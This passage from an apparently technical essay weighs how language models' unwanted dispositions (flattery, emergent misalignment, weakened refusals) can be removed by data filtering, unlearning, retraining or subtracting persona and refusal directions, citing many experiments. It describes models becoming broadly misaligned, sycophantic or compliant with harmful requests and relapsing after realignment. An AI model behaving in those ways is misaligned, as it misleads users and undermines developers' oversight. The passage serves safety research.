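Their example is a model that has learned to label shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the training data includes many circles but few stars. After perfect untraining, the model still labels the two circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the remaining examples, but it mislabels the star. After successful behaviour removal, it mislabels all circles and stars, including those outside the forget set, and still labels all other shapes correctly.

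Flattery is probably more like the circles. Suppose the base-2 log-odds of flattery start at −5, and 10,000 training examples each add 0.001. The total is then 5, a probability of 97%. Perfectly deleting 100 of the examples lowers the total to 4.9, which is still 97%. To reach even odds, the developer would have to find and delete 5,000 examples, and none would look suspicious, since each raises the odds by less than a tenth of a percent. The subtraction model therefore predicts that a disposition can survive untraining, so its survival doesn't count against the model. But a habit built up by 10,000 rewards would also survive the loss of 100 of them.

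The full forget set may be impossible to specify. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a partial forget set doesn't determine which behaviour to remove. For instance, ten replies that praise beginners' stories are all examples of flattery, kindness to beginners and conversations about fiction. Their definition also applies only where removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful target model. They doubt this holds for very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, which may come from many kinds of examples.

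The evidence for some harmful dispositions seems to be similarly scattered. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied the internal features behind emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many components that people can often interpret. They then searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A forget set for malice might therefore have to include a lot of ordinary fiction, and retraining without that fiction would also remove much of the model's knowledge of villains.

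Methods designed for one aim can also fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed to work from a complete list of the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when the list was incomplete.

### Leaving the data out from the start

Training without the relevant data avoids the need to remove anything later, provided the developer can recognise that data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge that could serve as a proxy for the ability to make biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last part of training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering.

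The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and their general knowledge did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. So for factual knowledge, the model without the evidence is a real and stable target.

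Filtering training data seems to remove dispositions less reliably than facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist harmful fine-tuning either. They speculate that the difference arises because facts are precise and come from a small part of the data, whereas a model can be toxic or comply with harmful requests without any precise knowledge. An explanation suggested in the other projects is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

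If that suggestion is right, it is a problem for simple deletion. The formula for removing evidence without using the retained data assumes that the deleted and retained data are independent given each hypothesis. But an example of refusal in the safety training may teach less to a model that has never seen what it is refusing to do, so removing the toxic text would change what the remaining examples contribute.

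Minder and colleagues' experiment on values included a model that learned nothing from documents a classifier had rated as harmful, which contained 5.5% of the training tokens. This filtered model still ranked learning and creativity highest, like the unfiltered model, so leaving out bad examples had much less effect on the model's values than adding the ethical reflections throughout pretraining.

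Filtering one stage of training may also leave support for a disposition in another. In this experiment, the reflections and many of the post-training examples cited numbered articles of a written constitution. For each of five articles in turn, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it. Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining still cited the missing article at 21% of the usual rate on average, while models never trained on the reflections did not cite it at all.

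A partly cleaned dataset can seem safe on misalignment tests while the remaining bad examples still affect the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad in a health advice dataset, and at 75% in a programming dataset. They also tracked a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. It became more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment tests.

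This fits the log-odds picture, in which evidence can accumulate before behaviour visibly changes. A habit that strengthens gradually but changes behaviour only past some threshold would produce the same result. The experiment also doesn't test deletion alone, because good answers replaced the bad ones and may have acted as contrary evidence.

### Gradient-based unlearning

Filtering comes too late for a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tested circuit breaking, a method that trains small additions to the network's weights. The additions change the internal activity that harmful texts produce, so that it no longer resembles the original activity, while leaving the activity for harmless texts as it was. Since the filtered models were trained from scratch without most of the relevant data, they show roughly what retrain equivalence would look like:

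| Test of the forbidden knowledge | Filtered from the start | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Low scores | Low scores |
| After further training on Wikipedia text | Scores stay low | Scores recover quickly |
| With the answer in the prompt | Uses the answer | Often fails to use it |

The two methods perform similarly on the ordinary test. But the Wikipedia text was unrelated to the topic, so it is unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts. Much of the knowledge that retraining would have removed must still have been in the weights after circuit breaking. Circuit breaking also impaired the model's ability to use facts given in the prompt. Retraining would have left that ability alone, because a model can read a fact in the prompt without already knowing it. The comparison is only approximate because the keyword filter also removed harmless biology.

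These results concern knowledge. The best evidence about a disposition comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment on refusals, in which the effect of gradient ascent depended on when the model had learned to refuse. Penalising particular sentences can also make paraphrases of them more probable, which Triantafillou and colleagues report happened with gradient ascent and a gentler variant, NPO. A developer who used either method to stop a model saying "this is brilliant" might make it more likely to say "I wouldn't change a word". Removal sometimes spreads further than intended too. In another experiment that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, unlearning the steps for theft could also remove the steps for making a bomb, perhaps because the model represents harmful replies in similar ways.

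### Further training on good behaviour

Developers can also train an unwanted disposition away with good examples, which adds contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After they trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%.

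The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one retrained on secure code. This fits a Bayesian account quite well, because a few good answers about health, like the good chats in the three-hypothesis example, can rule out general malice but not malice limited to code.

The result with secure code is harder to explain this way. Secure code is evidence against both kinds of malice, so it has to outweigh all 6,000 bad examples before an exact posterior would favour an aligned assistant again. There were only about 140 good examples, so each would need to count more than forty times as much as a bad one. Behaviour could change this quickly if the learner gives recent data more weight, or if a new habit suppresses the old one. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after 180 steps.

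Some reports of fast recovery may also depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could make the realigned model misaligned again. They used only one base model, but their result shows that a model can respond to the length of answers when a developer means to teach it about good advice.

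Training on good behaviour can change many traits at once. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three models from different companies a series of new characters, such as a sarcastic assistant and one devoted to human flourishing. Each model first learned to prefer replies in character over its own, then trained on reflections and conversations it had written in character. To measure the effects, they told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and asked another model to judge which it had chosen. They used 25,000 such judgments to rank about 150 traits.

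The training strengthened the traits it aimed for and weakened opposing ones. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. Strong shared evidence could make the models more alike by overwhelming their different priors, but deleting evidence should not. If a developer deleted only the evidence for flattery from three models, most of their other differences should remain.

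### Subtracting a direction

In the maze experiment, researchers subtracted a direction from a small network's activity to make a mouse ignore cheese. For language models, researchers usually estimate such directions from responses generated for the purpose. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues told each of three models to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses. The model's average internal activity during the suitable responses gave a vector for that character. Subtracting the average character vector from the ordinary assistant's average activity gave an "Assistant Axis", which measures how far a model has moved from its usual persona. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent single traits such as sycophancy in a similar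 way.

A vector like this captures how the finished model represents a trait, whatever caused the trait. It is not a sum of contributions from training examples, because the responses used to compute it were not in the training data. Suppose the model's activity measures 1 unit in the flattery direction before a developer trains it on thumbs-up ratings, and 3 units afterwards. It measures 6 units when the model is told to flatter and 0 when it is told to be candid, so the estimated vector is 6 units long. Subtracting the whole vector would take the model from 3 to −3. Returning it to 1 requires subtracting a third of the vector, and the developer can only work that out by knowing what the model measured before it was trained on the ratings.

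*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how subtracting a trait vector differs from deleting data. The researchers prepared training data that showed sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They also subtracted vectors for these traits from three models that had not been trained on those data. The models showed the traits in 4% to 34% of tests before subtraction and in less than 6% at the highest strength, although one model became much less coherent. Deleting the prepared data could not have caused this change, because the models had never learned from it.

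The timing of the estimate supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early in the pretraining of Apertus-8B, an open model, and used them to steer the finished chat version. The vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked, but those for evil had almost no effect. An early sycophancy vector can't contain anything contributed by later examples, yet a developer could use it to reduce sycophancy that came from fine-tuning.

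Steering along directions can still control emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues suppressed it in several misaligned models by subtracting the toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues steered single features to bring misaligned models close to their original misalignment rates, and steering the other way produced rates of up to 62% in aligned models. These results support the idea that narrow training strengthens a persona the model already had. But steering would also work if the feature were part of a habit that training had reinforced, because finding what controls a behaviour doesn't explain why training strengthened it.

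Some features become stronger in misaligned models, but others become weaker, and strengthening those again can realign the model, according to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. A posterior over characters would behave like this, because its probabilities sum to one, so a malicious character can gain probability only if others lose it. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when weakened. If the two sets of features were simply opposite ends of one log-odds scale, weakening these features should also have caused misalignment.

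The same kind of subtraction is possible with weights. In task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and subtracts the resulting change in weights. A more recent version by Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger uses two copies, trained on opposite behaviours. For flattery, the formula would be

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{flattering}} - \theta_{\text{candid}})$$

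where $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. Unlike steering, this changes the model permanently, but it also relies on new examples and a strength that the developer has to choose. Subtraction would exactly reverse the original training only if the developer subtracted the original change in weights and nothing had happened since. The result would then simply be the earlier checkpoint.

### Side effects on refusals

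Tang and colleagues mainly studied a preventive use of persona vectors. A developer adds the vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning, so that training has less need to build the trait into the weights, and stops adding it afterwards. The idea resembles inoculation prompting. Without the vector, fine-tuning on the prepared data raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait after fine-tuning with the strongest steering, and how often the model then complied with harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench:

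| Model and trait in the data | Trait with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

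The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the training data had weakened refusals and that the vector partly counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between benchmarks. For example, Qwen 14B's compliance with another set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run. Leaving out the prepared data would have kept both the trait and the refusals at their original levels, whereas steering left much of the trait in place in all but one case.

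Subtracting a direction can also remove a behaviour without removing the values a developer might expect to underlie it. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals from all their models, every model complied with harmful requests much more often. Scores on the tests of values also fell, but the models trained on ethical reflections throughout pretraining still scored highest. Refusals and choices in moral dilemmas therefore seem to depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

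### How quickly removed dispositions return

After an exact deletion, a model should take as long to learn the disposition again as one that never had it. Measuring relearning time is a more demanding test than checking whether the behaviour has stopped. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied this test to models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model on misaligned replies for varying lengths of time, then on good replies. They then trained it on the misaligned replies again, starting from the point in the second stage where its misalignment was closest to its original level.

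After further training on good behaviour, all the models behaved about equally well, but those first trained longest on misaligned replies became misaligned fastest when trained on such replies again. A few steps could restore the full effect. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to be safe, and when they trained them to write positive or negative film reviews. The training on good behaviour had therefore not removed all the effects of the first training, and the behavioural tests did not detect what remained.

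Their theory offers an explanation. In its simplest case, a model chooses among a fixed set of replies and stores one score for each. Let $S$ be the probability that the reply is aligned. Let $a$ be the distribution over replies when the model gives an aligned one, $b$ the distribution when it gives a misaligned one, and $p$ the distribution of replies in the new training data. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes $S$ by approximately

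$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(a-b)\cdot p \;-\; S\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + (1-S)\,\lVert b\rVert^2\Big]$$

The term $(a-b)\cdot p$ is the pull of the new data, which depends on whether they look more like the model's aligned or misaligned replies. The other two terms push the model away from its current behavior, most strongly when its replies are concentrated on a few possibilities.

Suppose two models each misbehave 1% of the time. One spreads this 1% evenly over a hundred bad replies. The other was previously trained on one of these replies, which now makes up half of its 1%. If both now train on that reply, the first step increases misbehaviour fifty times as much in the second model, provided the models' good replies are varied enough for the last two terms to be negligible. Before this step, a test that only counts misbehaviour would have given both models the same score. Huang and colleagues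 could not measure the terms of this equation in a large model, so their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly.

A Bayesian learner could also relapse faster the second time if the good replies had not ruled out a narrower hypothesis, such as that the model is malicious only in certain contexts. A learner with only two hypotheses could not relapse faster, because once its log-odds return to their starting value, each new bad example shifts them as much as it did the first time. The result therefore shows that contrary evidence is not equivalent to deletion, but it is consistent with both a Bayesian learner with several hypotheses and a learner of habits.

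Changes caused by unrelated training are harder to explain as subtraction. Evidence that every hypothesis predicts equally well should leave a posterior unchanged. Yet Huang and colleagues found that models trained to be safe became less safe after further training on ordinary instructions, and did so faster if their safety training had used a narrow range of replies. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept it at about 2%.

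A defender could argue that ordinary instructions aren't neutral, because they show an assistant that always complies. That plausibly explains some of the lost refusals, but not why Wikipedia text, which contains no assistant, restored knowledge after circuit breaking. Interference between old and new learning explains both cases more simply.

Dispositions can also return by a different route if their original cause remains. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on bad advice in narrow fields but penalised any strengthening of a few internal features that control emergent misalignment. Across six fields, this reduced broad misalignment by 93%, while making the model only about 4% worse at giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. With much longer training, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. The bad examples were still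 in the training data, and the penalty blocked only some of the ways the network could learn from them.
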